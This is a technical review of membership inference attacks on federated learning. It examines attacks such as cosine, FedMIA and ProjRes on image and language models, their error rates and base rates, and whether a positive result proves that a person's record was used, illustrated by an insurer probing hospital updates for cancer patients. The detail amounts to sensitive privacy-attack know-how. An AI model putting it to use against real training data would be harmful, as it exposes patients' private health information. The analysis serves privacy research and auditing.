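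Step 2 of the attack should prevent this by dropping the owner, but it can't with ten clients. The filter removes a client only if its value is more than three standard deviations above the mean of the other clients being compared, including itself. With nine such clients, no value can be more than $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.83, standard deviations above the mean, so the filter needs at least 11 to remove any. In the main experiments, the owner therefore always stayed in the reference and lowered the insiders' scores.

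At an FPR of 0.1%, an attack wrongly flags five or six of the 5,500 non-members as members. If all of those were outsiders, the FPR for outsiders would be about 0.55%. In *United We Defend*, where 9,000 of the 10,000 non-members were insiders, the FPR for outsiders could be as high as 1% at the same overall rate. Neither paper gives separate attack rates for the two groups in its main comparison. Outsiders matter most to the insurer in the cancer example, because a person whose record is not in this hospital's data is usually not in another participant's data either.

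The DermNet figures have a simpler problem in that they rest on few non-members. The same procedure gives about 1,750, so an FPR of 0.1% allows one or two false positives. For the diffusion model it gives 1,000, so a single image sets the threshold. This may explain why the averaged loss identified 32.2% of the members on ResNet18 with DermNet when its AUC was only 0.52. For both figures to be true, the remaining members must score below a random non-member about 70% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that works.

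### When the label gives the answer away

Clients in a real federation seldom have the same mix of labels. Researchers imitate this by drawing each client's mix from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\beta$ controls how even the mix is. With a large $\beta$ all clients have similar labels, and with a small $\beta$ each has mostly a few classes. Both groups ran this test on ResNet18 with CIFAR-100:

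| Label mix | Averaged cosine, Zhu and colleagues | FedMIA, Zhu and colleagues | Averaged cosine, *United We Defend* | FedMIA, *United We Defend* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 44.0% | 68.7% | 6.0% | 12.6% |
| $\beta = 10$ | 60.2% | 70.7% | 10.7% | 26.5% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 71.1% | 81.0% | 35.2% | 58.6% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | not tested | not tested | 57.4% | 76.0% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 94.3% | 98.9% | not tested | not tested |

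On CIFAR-10, the effect in *United We Defend* was even larger. FedMIA found 0.54% of the members when labels were evenly distributed and 47.2% at $\beta = 1$, and its AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.94.

These attacks look almost perfect at $\beta = 0.1$, but part of the success comes from the labels. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a client holds only one class, the label alone is a strong basis for guessing membership. FedMIA's correction doesn't help because it removes only directions that all clients share. If only the target client has pictures of a certain disease, the direction common to those pictures appears in its update and in no other client's, so a non-member with the same disease also scores well above the reference.

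The choice of non-members hides most of these mistakes. Suppose the target client holds all the training pictures of ten of the 100 classes. The only non-members from those classes are then about 100 of the outsiders, and the other 5,400 non-members are easy to reject by class. If the attack rejects all 5,400, a nominal FPR of 0.1% still lets through five or six non-members, which is about 5% of those that share the client's classes.

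Labels can't explain everything. A single update should also reveal which classes a client holds, but the one-round cosine found only slightly more of the members at $\beta = 0.1$ (6.92%) than with even labels (5.48%). A fairer test would use non-members with the same label mix as the members and report how well an attacker does from the label alone. Until someone runs this test, the results with even labels are the better evidence about individual records.

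### Where the text and the tables disagree

Zhu and colleagues' discussion sometimes conflicts with their own results. For AlexNet on DermNet, the discussion reports about 0.27% for the one-round cosine attack, but the table lists 9.53% for that attack and 0.27% for the loss attack. For the diffusion model on CIFAR-100, the discussion reports the gradient-difference attack's scores as those of the loss and cosine attacks.

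The discussion also overstates FedMIA's lead. It says FedMIA was twice as successful as the averaged cosine at round 200, and that both declined only slightly afterwards. In the final results, the ratio is 1.2 on AlexNet and 1.6 on ResNet18. FedMIA also didn't always come first. On ResNet18 with DermNet, the averaged loss found slightly more members than FedMIA's cosine version, and the gradient-difference attack had the highest AUC. The discussion of defences treats a higher score as a sign of a stronger attack, but the table defines it as a sign of a weaker one.

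These slips don't affect the measured values, but they make it risky to rely on the paper's prose when citing it. The same attack name can also refer to different tests. Lee and colleagues describe the cosine and gradient-difference attacks as calculating differences between gradients from consecutive rounds. Comparing the target's gradient with one update is a different test, so a re-run of "the gradient-difference attack" is informative only if it computes the same thing as the original.

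### Other data and larger federations

Nearly all the independent evidence comes from small images. *Find a Scapegoat*, a 2025 paper on an active attack, gives indirect evidence on tabular data. A baseline labelled only "Passive" was 64.3% accurate on the hospital records of Texas100 under FedAvg, and 58.0% on CIFAR-10. An attack that pushes the model away from the target record reached 82.6% and 72.7%. The results suggest that passive attacks can get some information from tabular records, but these figures are accuracies rather than true-positive rates at a low FPR, and the baseline may not be a cosine attack.

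For language models, *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) reports that gradients are not orthogonal and that both attacks fail.

The largest federations in the tests by Zhu and colleagues and in *United We Defend* had 30 clients. That is a realistic size for a group of hospitals, though less than half of the 71 sites in the glioblastoma project. A federation for a phone keyboard, by contrast, has a huge number of users, each of whom takes part rarely. Its server would have plenty of other clients for FedMIA's reference, but it might receive updates from the target client only once or twice, so the attack would lack the repeated observations that produced most of its success.

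## Whether more parameters always mean more leakage

A bigger model does not always leak more about its training records. *Effective passive membership inference attacks in federated learning against overparameterized models* reports stronger attacks on more overparameterised networks, and the orthogonal model gives a reason, since the separation grows as $\sqrt{d/n}$. That leakage increases with model size is a theorem in one simple setting, though even there it has an exception. For ordinary neural networks, whether bigger models leak more depends on how long training runs, and for federated language models the cosine attack does worse on the biggest models.

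Most of the evidence for and against the claim comes from attacks in which the attacker queries a finished model and never sees an update. It therefore applies only indirectly to an observer in federated learning.

### A setting where the claim is a theorem

In *Parameters or Privacy*, Tan and colleagues studied linear regression. Each record has a long list of independent, normally distributed features, and its label is a weighted sum of all of them plus noise. The model uses only the first $p$ features, so it has $p$ parameters, and it trains on $n$ records. When $p$ is larger than $n$, infinitely many parameter settings fit every label exactly, and training selects the one whose parameters are smallest overall.

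The attacker sees the target record's features and the model's prediction, and knows the data distribution and the training method, but doesn't know the record's true label. Tan and colleagues withheld the label because a model that fits its training labels exactly has zero loss on every member. An attacker with the label could identify members perfectly as soon as $p$ exceeded $n$, and adding more parameters would make no difference.

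The theorem gives the distribution of the prediction in both cases. It is a bell curve centred on zero whether or not the record is a member, and only the spread differs. For a typical record, when far more features exist than the model uses, the variances are approximately

$$\sigma^2_{\text{non-member}} \approx (1+\sigma^2)\,\frac{n}{p-n}, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{member}} \approx 1+\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and the rest of the label has variance 1. The model reproduces a member's label exactly, so predictions for members vary as much as labels do. Predictions for non-members shrink towards zero as $p$ grows. With more than two parameters per record, the best attack therefore flags records whose predictions are far from zero.

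Tan and colleagues measure success by membership advantage, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect attack gives 1. The approximate variances imply the following values:

| Parameters per record | Advantage of the best attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.14% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 2% |
| 11 | 0.50 | 30% |
| 101 | 0.80 | 74% |
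| 1,001 | 0.93 | 92% |

Even in this setting, leakage does not always grow with the number of parameters. It falls to zero at two parameters per record, where members and non-members have the same spread, and rises after that.

Tan and colleagues found the same rise in simulations of three more complex models. One was a simple nonlinear network with random, untrained first-layer weights. Another predicted labels from many features that all depended on 20 hidden factors. The third fitted a curve through 128 readings, and the attacker asked whether a reading from a particular time was among them. If the readings are a patient's blood glucose, the answer reveals whether the patient visited the hospital at that time.

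The theorem is limited as a guide to real models because its regression model memorises its records but learns almost nothing that helps it predict new ones. In one of the paper's examples, with 100 records, 3,000 features and noise of variance 1, the paper's formula gives an expected squared error of about 2.001 when the model uses every feature. Predicting zero for everybody gives an error of 2. People choose overparameterised networks, by contrast, because they can memorise their training data and still do well on new data.

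### Wider networks at the same accuracy

In *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2022) examined models that do improve as they grow. Their theory covers logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes, on data where a few strong features carry all the useful information. The data also has many weak, irrelevant features, which let the model fit the noise in individual labels without much effect on its other predictions. Adding parameters adds more of these weak features.

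They also worked out how training on a record changes the model's output for that record. Let $v$ be the output of a model trained without the record and $z$ the output after adding it. For a label $y$ of 0 or 1,

$$z = v + \kappa\,\big(y - s(z)\big),$$

where $s(z)$ is the predicted probability of class 1, and $\kappa$ is a positive number that depends on the data, the model's size and the regularisation. Training pulls the output towards the label. If a model trained without the record would give its true class a probability of 50%, adding the record raises this to 60% when $\kappa$ is 1, to 84% when $\kappa$ is 10, and to 97% when $\kappa$ is 100. The attacker looks for this pull.

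Ridge regularisation, which penalises large parameter values, weakens this effect. But if its strength stays fixed while the number of parameters per record grows without limit, the attacker's advantage still tends to 1, even if the attacker only applies one loss threshold to every record. The claim that bigger models leak more is therefore a theorem here too, this time for models that can generalise, provided the regularisation strength stays fixed.

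Tan and colleagues trained networks of different widths on the Purchase100 shopping records, CIFAR-10 images and a translation task, using early stopping as the regulariser. When they stopped each network at its best validation accuracy, the wider networks made fewer errors but leaked more. When they stopped each network at the same test error, the wider ones leaked less, provided that the error was reasonably low. Wider networks were also more accurate at equal leakage. They seem to learn the general pattern faster than they memorise individual records, so stopping early gives them most of the benefit of training with less leakage.

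Leakage kept rising with further training after test error levelled off, so someone tracking only the error rate would miss the increase. Leakage rose because the loss kept falling faster on training records than on new ones.

*Parameters or Privacy* finds that, in its regression setting, stronger ridge regularisation increases leakage when the model is highly overparameterised, which seems to contradict this work. The difference probably comes from what the attackers know. Ridge regularisation shrinks predictions for non-members more than for members, which helps an attacker who has no label and can only compare spreads. An attacker with the label can already identify every member when an unregularised model fits the data exactly, so regularisation can't help that attacker. The observer in federated learning is assumed to have the label, so the later paper is more relevant.

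### Overfitting as the rival explanation

A wider network may leak more only because it overfits more. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define generalisation error as the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records. They then analyse a very simple attack. If the loss can never exceed $B$, the attacker labels a record with loss $\ell$ a non-member with probability $\ell/B$. The attack's advantage is exactly

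$$\frac{\text{generalisation error}}{B}.$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a correct one, this attack is the baseline that labels every correctly classified record a member. Its advantage equals the gap between training and test accuracy, which is 0.66 for the CIFAR-100 model of Chang and colleagues. The formula for the advantage does not include the number of parameters.

Yeom and colleagues also ran a one-query attack on image networks. It labels a record a member if the record's loss is below the average training loss. The attack found more than 99% of the members on all three datasets, but its precision was 50.5% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 69.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.4% on CIFAR-100. Networks of the same design thus leaked almost nothing about the easiest images and more as the images became harder to classify. However, these experiments can't fully separate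 the effect of size from that of overfitting, because Yeom and colleagues varied the networks' width in order to vary how much they overfitted.

They also proved that a model can leak without overfitting. In their construction, the training program uses secret keys to derive extra records from each real one and trains on those too. An attacker with the keys derives the same extra records from the target and checks whether the model predicts their labels correctly. The model's accuracy hardly changes, yet the attacker can identify members almost perfectly. The attack isn't passive, because the attacker has to tamper with the training software.

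A first-round FedSGD update is a simpler example. The newly initialised model has not trained on anyone's records, so it can't have overfitted to them. But the update is an average of per-record gradients, including the target's if the target is in the batch. It is uncertain whether the cosine attack can find the target's gradient at that stage, because gradients from records of the same class are strongly aligned early in training.

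The attackers in these studies see quite different things:

| Work | What the attacker sees of the model | Label | What else it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Parameters or Privacy* | Its prediction | No | Data distribution and training method |
| *A Blessing of Dimensionality* | Its output or loss | Yes | Reference models, for the neural networks |
| Yeom and colleagues | Its output | Yes | Average training loss, for the one-query attack |
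| Cosine attack | Its parameters and a client's update | Yes | A threshold |

Results from the first three rows don't carry over directly to the last. Early stopping, for example, limits how much a finished model's outputs reveal about its members. In federated learning, it gives the observer fewer updates but doesn't remove any record's gradient from the updates the client has already sent.

### Why the cosine attack fails on language models

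Language models are the obvious test of the claim for attacks on updates, since they have far more parameters than the image classifiers in earlier tests. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, from April 2026, compares seven existing attacks on four of them. In the tests, 30 clients fine-tuned a pre-trained model with FedSGD, each sending the gradient of a batch of 16 texts. The attacker used the updates from round 50. The ranges in the table cover four collections of text:

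| Model | Cosine attack, AUC | Gradient-difference attack, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.58 to 0.75 | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| GPT2-Large | 0.53 to 0.71 | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.45 to 0.57 | 0.53 to 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.46 to 0.58 | 0.54 to 0.59 |

Each AUC comes from 100 members and 100 non-members, so chance alone would move it by about 0.04 either way. On the two largest models, the cosine attack is therefore hard to distinguish from guessing.

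In the paper's discussion of computing costs, the researchers explain that hardware limits forced them to run Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B with only their first two transformer layers, so the models were smaller than their names suggest. If the attack tests had the same limit, the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because removing most of a model also changes its gradients.

The results could be weak partly because clients train only a small part of the model. In these tests they trained adapters, which are small pairs of layers inserted into a model whose other weights stay frozen. The first layer of an adapter halves the length of the list of numbers passing through it, and the second restores it. For BERT-Base, which has 12 transformer layers and uses lists of 768 numbers, the adapters have about 7 million weights, compared with about 110 million in the original model. An observer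 sees gradients only for the adapter weights.

That can't be the main reason, though. Seven million parameters for 16 records is still more than 400,000 per record. If gradients were isotropic in that space, members would be more than 600 standard deviations above non-members. The effective dimension must be far below the number of trainable weights.

Shared directions explain this better. A language model represents each token, a word or part of one, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers passed 50 sentences through BERT-Base and found that the cosines between their embeddings lay between 0.91 and 1. The gradient of a linear layer for one embedding $x$ is the product of $x$ and an error signal $\delta$, which gives how the loss changes with each of the layer's outputs. As in the last layer of an image classifier, the cosine of two such gradients splits into

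$$\cos(x,x')\cdot\cos(\delta,\delta').$$

With language models, the first factor is close to 1 for almost any pair of texts, so only the error signals, which depend heavily on the label, can separate the gradients.

A made-up example shows the effect at its strongest. Suppose the task has two classes, as in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. In the output layer, the error signals of two sentences with the same label point the same way, and those of sentences with different labels point opposite ways. If all embeddings have a cosine of 0.95 with one another, every pair of gradients has a cosine of 0.95 or −0.95. Let all gradients have length 1 and add up a batch of 16. The inner products of the target's gradient with the sum are:

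| Labels in the batch | Non-member | Member |
|---|---|---|
| 8 like the target's, 8 unlike | 0 | 0.05 |
| 10 like the target's, 6 unlike | 3.80 | 3.85 |

Membership adds 0.05 to the score, while a small change in the mix of labels adds 3.80, so an attacker who does not know the mix has almost no chance of detecting membership. The problem is less extreme in practice because adapters sit deeper in the model, where error signals vary more.

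This may also be why FedMIA does no better, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.56 on the two largest models. Comparing the target client's update with the others removes a direction that all updates share equally. But the mix of labels in a batch of 16 varies by chance between clients, so its effect on the updates may remain.

### How ProjRes uses the same updates

The researchers' own attack, ProjRes, identified members almost perfectly in many of the tests where the cosine attack failed. The updates in those tests therefore contained membership information that the cosine attack could not extract.

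ProjRes looks at one linear layer at a time. Let the batch contain $N$ token embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_N$, each a column of $D$ numbers, and let the layer have $M$ outputs. The layer's weight gradient is

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i\,\delta_i^{\top}.$$

Each column of $G$ is a weighted sum of the embeddings that entered the layer. The columns therefore lie in the span of those embeddings, the set of all vectors that one can build by scaling and adding them. The attack has four steps:

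1. Run the target text through the model up to the trainable layer and record its embedding.
2. Take the layer's gradient $G$ from the client's update and find the space that its columns span.
3. Project the embedding onto this space, which gives the closest point to it within the space.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the embedding and its projection. If this residual is below a threshold, label the text a member.

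Suppose two embeddings, $x_1 = (1,0,1)$ and $x_2 = (0,1,1)$, enter a layer with two outputs, with error signals $\delta_1 = (1,2)$ and $\delta_2 = (1,-1)$. The columns of the gradient are $x_1 + x_2 = (1,1,2)$ and $2x_1 - x_2 = (2,-1,1)$. They span the plane of points whose third coordinate is the sum of the first two. Both members lie in this plane, so their residuals are 0.

A non-member with the embedding $(1, 0, 0.9)$ has a cosine of 0.999 with $x_1$, an angle of only about three degrees. But it lies slightly outside the plane, and its residual is 0.1, ten times the researchers' recommended threshold of 0.01. The cosine attack requires different records to have nearly orthogonal gradients. ProjRes only requires the embeddings to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, which can be true even of very similar embeddings.

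The method can work exactly only if

$$N \le \min(D-1,\; M).$$

If $N$ reaches $D$, independent embeddings fill the whole space, so every text has a residual of zero. If $N$ exceeds $M$, the gradient has too few columns to span all the embeddings, so members have nonzero residuals too. The error signals must also be independent, or the columns will span a smaller space than the embeddings do.

For the adapters in these tests, $M$ is half of $D$ and so sets the limit. The table gives the limit in brackets after each model's name, then the AUC of ProjRes for batches of 16:

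| Texts | Average words in a batch | BERT-Base (384) | GPT2-Large (640) | Llama3-8B (2,048) | Qwen2.5-14B (2,560) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, single sentences | 123 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Yelp, short tips | 183 | 0.894 | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.933 |
| SST, film-review sentences | 306 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| IMDB, full film reviews | 3,741 | 0.807 | 0.819 | 0.731 | 0.867 |

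The paper labels the text lengths as characters, but they only make sense as words. A text has somewhat more tokens than words, so these counts are rough.

The IMDB batches exceed the limit for every model, and ProjRes is imperfect on all of them. The CoLA and SST batches are below the limit on average, and the AUC is 1. Yelp is an exception, because ProjRes is imperfect even though the average batch is well below the limit. The researchers attribute this to padding, which extends every text in a batch to the length of the longest one, since Yelp tips vary a lot in length. Padding could explain the result for BERT-Base, whose limit allows 24 tokens per text. It is a less convincing explanation for Llama3-8B, whose limit allows 128 tokens per text, because the longest Yelp tip in the collection has 113 words.

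Overfitting has little to do with these results. On BERT-Base with CoLA, the AUC was 1.0 after one epoch and after 400. The number of adapters didn't matter either. Using one adapter instead of twelve cuts the trainable weights from about 7 million to 590,000, but the AUC remained 1.0 wherever the researchers put it in the model.

### Where ProjRes stops working

A perfect AUC on 100 members and 100 non-members does not show that false alarms are extremely rare. At the recommended threshold of 0.01, ProjRes flagged none of the non-members for BERT-Base on CoLA. Zero errors in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, thirty times the 0.1% at which Zhu and colleagues compared attacks. On Yelp, the same threshold also gave no false alarms but missed 16% of the members. At a threshold of 0.05, ProjRes wrongly flagged 15% of the CoLA non-members, so the threshold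 matters even when the AUC is perfect. The researchers suggest using non-member data to set it if 0.01 is unsuitable.

Leakage also depends on the number of texts in the batch. With SST sentences and Qwen2.5-14B, ProjRes had an AUC of 1.000 at batch sizes up to 64 for every kind of trainable layer tested. For the adapter with 2,560 outputs, the AUC fell to 0.983 at a batch size of 128, 0.947 at 256 and 0.637 at 1,024. A batch of 128 such sentences has about 2,450 words, so the decline starts about where the rank condition predicts.

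Other layers don't follow the condition as closely. Qwen's query projection, part of its attention mechanism, takes embeddings of 5,120 numbers and has as many outputs. The attack on this layer has a reported AUC of 0.953 for a batch of 1,024 sentences, even though the batch's roughly 19,600 words should fill the whole space and make the attack useless. Many tokens probably have error signals so weak that they barely contribute to the gradient, so far fewer than 19,600 embeddings matter. The measurements may also be wrong. For all five kinds of layer, the results for batches of 640 and 786 are identical to those for 384 and 512, which looks like a copying error.

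A more serious limitation is that all of these tests used the FedSGD protocol. Rashid, Dasu and colleagues point out in *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* that FedAvg and its variants are more common in practice.

The span argument still partly holds when clients take many local steps, as in FedAvg. The layers below the first adapter are frozen, so a text produces the same embeddings there in every local pass. With plain gradient steps, the total change in the adapter's first layer is still a sum of products $x_i\delta_i^{\top}$. Repeated passes over the same texts add no new embeddings, but $N$ is now the number of tokens in the client's whole training set. A client with 600 SST sentences has about 11,500 words, far above BERT-Base's limit of 384 and Qwen's of 2,560. A client with 20 such sentences would be at about BERT-Base's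 limit. ProjRes could therefore work against a phone user with a handful of messages but not against a hospital with thousands of notes, even if both train the same model.

Two further complications would weaken it under FedAvg. The embeddings in later adapters change as the earlier adapters train, so each pass adds new ones. Many clients also use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step separately, so the resulting change no longer has to lie in the span of the embeddings.

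### Counting dimensions instead of parameters

Parameter counts are a misleading guide to leakage because they include weights that the client never sends and weights whose gradients add no new direction. The cosine attack depends on the effective dimension of the gradients in the update, relative to the number of records the client combined. ProjRes depends on the input and output size of one trainable layer, relative to the number of tokens. A 14-billion-parameter model with narrow adapters can therefore be safer against ProjRes than a much smaller model that sends the gradient of a wide layer.

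Making a layer wider doesn't necessarily help the attacker. Transformers often expand embeddings inside a layer, for example from 768 to 3,072 numbers in BERT-Base. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* includes a proof that this expansion adds no independent directions, because multiplying a set of vectors by a matrix cannot increase the number of dimensions they span. But the proof treats the expansion as purely linear. Real transformers apply a nonlinear function to the expanded numbers before passing them to the next layer, which can create new directions. Computing the rank of the embeddings that enter a wide layer shows whether that layer gives the attacker 768 useful dimensions or closer to 3,072 in a particular model.

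## What a positive result proves about one record

Suppose the insurer in the cancer example runs a cosine attack on a hospital's updates, and one customer's record scores above the threshold. The insurer might conclude that the score is high, that the hospital trained on this record, or that the customer has cancer. The first conclusion needs no further information, since anyone with the same updates would compute the same score. To conclude that the hospital trained on the record, the insurer must also know how often non-members score this high and how likely membership was before the test. To conclude that the customer has cancer, it must know who else is in the hospital's data.

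### Base rates

If a share $\pi$ of the tested records are members, the probability that a flagged record is a member is

$$\frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

In the AlexNet tests by Zhu and colleagues on CIFAR-100, the cosine averaged over 300 rounds found 54.66% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, and the cosine from one round found 7.26%. These rates give the following probabilities that a positive is right:

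| Members among the tested records | Averaged cosine | One-round cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 85% | 42% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 35% | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.7% |

For example, if one record in a thousand is a member, a million records contain 1,000 members and 999,000 non-members. The averaged cosine flags 547 of the members and 999 of the non-members, so about two in three positives are wrong.

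The first row corresponds to the usual research game. An insurer that screens its whole customer list is much further down the table. About 1 in 166 people in Spain receive a cancer diagnosis in a given year. Even if this hospital had trained on all of their records, a positive from the averaged cosine would be right only 77% of the time, and a positive from a single round would be right 31% of the time. The patients of one hospital with one kind of cancer are a much smaller group, so a positive would be right even less often.

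A positive result can do harm even when it is far from proof. If one record in a thousand is a member, a positive from the averaged cosine raises the probability of membership from 0.1% to 35%, and an insurer could well act on that. A negative result changes the probability much less. If half the records are members, a negative from the averaged cosine lowers it from 50% to 31%, and a negative from one round lowers it only to 48%.

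If half of the hospital's records came from healthy volunteers, the 35% chance of membership would imply only about an 18% chance of cancer, plus a little for the chance that the person is a non-member with the disease.

The 0.1% false-positive rate is uncertain because only five or six false positives set the threshold. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.2%, which would put the 35% chance that a positive is correct anywhere between about 20% and 60%. In the worst case for this test, the false-positive rate for records that no client trained on would be 0.55%, and a positive on a list made up mostly of such records would be correct only 9% of the time.

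### Error rates without known non-members

Researchers can measure a false positive rate (FPR) because they know which records they left out of training. The standard membership game, as Carlini and colleagues define it, also gives the attacker access to the population that the training data came from. An attacker without such data can still compute a score, but needs some other way to find out how often non-members reach it.

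The error rate of the gradient-difference attack's zero threshold depends on the effective dimension of the gradients. If one in every thousand records tested is a member, a positive result is correct about half the time when gradients vary in 38 independent directions per record, but less than 2% of the time when they vary in 10. The attacker would use the same threshold in both cases and could not tell from the target's score alone which case applied.

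FedMIA takes its reference from the other clients' updates, so with ten clients it estimates a mean and a standard deviation from nine numbers. Even if the scores were exactly normal, a cut-off at the fitted distribution's top 0.1% would flag about 1.2% of non-members, because a standard deviation estimated from nine values is often too small.

Averaging over rounds adds another difficulty, because the right threshold depends on how correlated the rounds are. If 300 rounds were independent, a non-member's average position in the fitted distributions would exceed about 0.55 only 0.1% of the time. If every round repeated the same evidence, the threshold would have to be 0.999 to give the same false positive rate. Real rounds are somewhere in between, and measuring where requires records known to be non-members. Zhu and colleagues leave the threshold as an input to their algorithm.

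The attacker could rank the clients instead of assuming a normal distribution. If the clients' data were interchangeable and none had trained on the record, the target client would rank first among ten by luck one time in ten. That 10% is the lowest false positive rate that ranking can guarantee with ten clients, and reaching 0.1% would take 1,000 clients. But the clients may not be interchangeable. If only one is a children's hospital, it may rank first for any child's record, even one it never trained on.

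The remaining option is to collect non-members. If none of 3,000 is wrongly flagged as a member, the attacker can be about 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.1% for records of that kind.

### Whether membership inference can be proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that even a good set of non-members isn't enough to prove membership. They consider an author who wants to convince a judge that a company trained a large model on the author's text. The relevant false-positive rate is the chance that the attack would still have flagged this text if the model had been trained without it, and testing one model on other texts doesn't measure that chance.

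A test's false-positive rate on one text can differ from its rate on other texts. In a contrived example, a model that was not trained on the target text is equally likely to have a loss of 0 or 1 on it, depending on chance in training. Its loss on every other unseen text is always 1. A test that flags low losses then has a 50% false-positive rate on the target text, but measuring the rate on any number of other unseen texts would give zero.

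Real non-members also tend to differ from the target. Articles written after a model's training cut-off mention later events, so the model's outputs on them may differ from its outputs on the target even if it trained on neither. Using texts from just before and just after the cut-off reduces this problem, but the test then works only for texts from that short period. The company may also have collected that source well before the cut-off, in which case none of those texts would be members.

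Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference when the tester controls the training data, as in research on defences and in privacy audits. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) similarly distinguishes an owner who attacks its own model before release from an outsider whose claim the owner may want to refute. A hospital can recompute its update with and without a patient's record to measure the record's effect, which an eavesdropper can only guess.

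Federated learning makes it easier to sample what would have happened without the target record. For a large commercial model, this means retraining, which is prohibitively expensive. An observer of FedSGD already has the model that the client started from, and only the client's other records are unknown. The observer could simulate many possible updates with little compute by averaging gradients over different sets of similar records. But it would need those similar records, which are the shadow data that the cosine attack was meant to work without.

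One test that Zhang and colleagues endorse gives a known error rate without any assumption about gradients. The data owner draws one item at random from a set of $N$ made-up candidates and publishes only that one. If the model wasn't trained on the item, the attack has at most a $k/N$ chance of ranking it among the top $k$. A hospital could plant one of 1,000 invented records in its data and check whether an attack on its updates ranks that record first. A first-place ranking would be strong evidence that the updates leak, but it wouldn't give the error rate for any real patient's record. A passive eavesdropper can't use this test because it can't plant records.

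### Copies, near-copies and shared records

Zhang and colleagues also ask whether "not trained on this record" should cover a model trained on an almost identical record. This matters for the cosine attack because the attack depends on gradient direction, and similar records can have similar gradients.

If a client holds two exact copies of a record among many others, the record's gradient enters the update twice and its cosine with the update roughly doubles. If the client deletes one copy, the attack can still flag the other. That positive is correct, but the attack can't identify which database entry caused it.

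The attack can flag a target that the client never trained on if the client trained on a similar record. Suppose that record's gradient has a cosine of $c$ with the target's, and all other gradients are orthogonal. The target's expected cosine with the update is then $c/\sqrt{n}$, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a member. With 1,000 records and an effective dimension of a million, a member scores about 32 standard deviations above an unrelated record. A non-member with $c = 0.9$ scores 28 standard deviations above an unrelated record, so the attack is almost certain to flag it. Even with $c = 0.1$, the target crosses a threshold set at an FPR of 0.1% about half the time. More dimensions make this worse, because the attack then also detects weaker resemblances.

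Two photographs of one patient's skin can produce similar gradients. If the hospital trained on one and the attacker holds the other, a positive result correctly indicates that the hospital trained on the patient's data, even though it didn't train on the attacker's photograph. If the lighting or angle makes the gradients very different, the attack may miss the patient. A training photograph of another patient with a similar-looking rash could also produce a positive, and the attacker couldn't distinguish the two cases from the score alone.

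A record can also belong to two clients, for example when a patient moves and the new hospital copies the file. Zhu and colleagues assume that no two clients share a record. If two hospitals do, an eavesdropper on either link can get a correct positive, but can't conclude from it that the other hospital lacks the record, or even that the hospital on that link treated the patient.

FedMIA includes the second hospital's score in the reference distribution for the first. Suppose both hospitals score 5, and the other eight clients score around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The target client's position in the reference distribution falls from almost exactly 1 to 0.992, which matters little unless the threshold is very strict. With two other holders it falls to about 0.96, and if every client held the record, no client would stand out. The attack therefore tends to miss records that many clients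 hold.

### A record or a person

The insurer wants to know about a person, and may not have the exact record that the hospital used. *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suri, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) studies this case. The attacker has some data from the person and tries to determine whether anyone in the federation trained on any of that person's data.

One experiment used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits by 3,500 people. Half of the writers were members, and their images were spread across 16 clients. The clients trained on half of each member's images, and the attacker received samples only from the other half. The attack flags a writer if the final global model has a low loss on enough of these samples. It found 89% of the members, and 79% of the writers it flagged were members.

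The attack worked without any exact training records. But half of the writers were members, and these figures imply a false positive rate of about 24%. If one person in 1,000 were a member, only about 0.4% of positive results would be correct. The attacker also needed people whose membership it already knew to set the threshold. The main tests used 100 such people. The attack was close to guessing with one, but already worked well with five.

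The test also depends on people being recognisably different. Suri and colleagues repeated it on lines from Shakespeare's plays, treating each of 660 characters as a person and training a model to predict the next letter. The test was 50% accurate when it used other lines by the same character and 51% accurate when it used the exact training lines. The model's loss was nearly the same for characters inside and outside the training data, probably because they all use letters in much the same way.

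This attack uses the global model, so it doesn't identify which client held the patient's data. An attacker who wants to know whether any client trained on the patient's data could run the cosine attack on every photograph it has of the patient and treat any positive as a yes. But with ten photographs and an FPR of 0.1% for each, the chance of wrongly flagging a patient could be as high as 1%.

### How regulators treat a successful attack

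The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous data, so a developer who can show that a trained model is anonymous can use it without GDPR obligations. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) works to ensure that national regulators apply the law consistently. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. Regulators must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data, given the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

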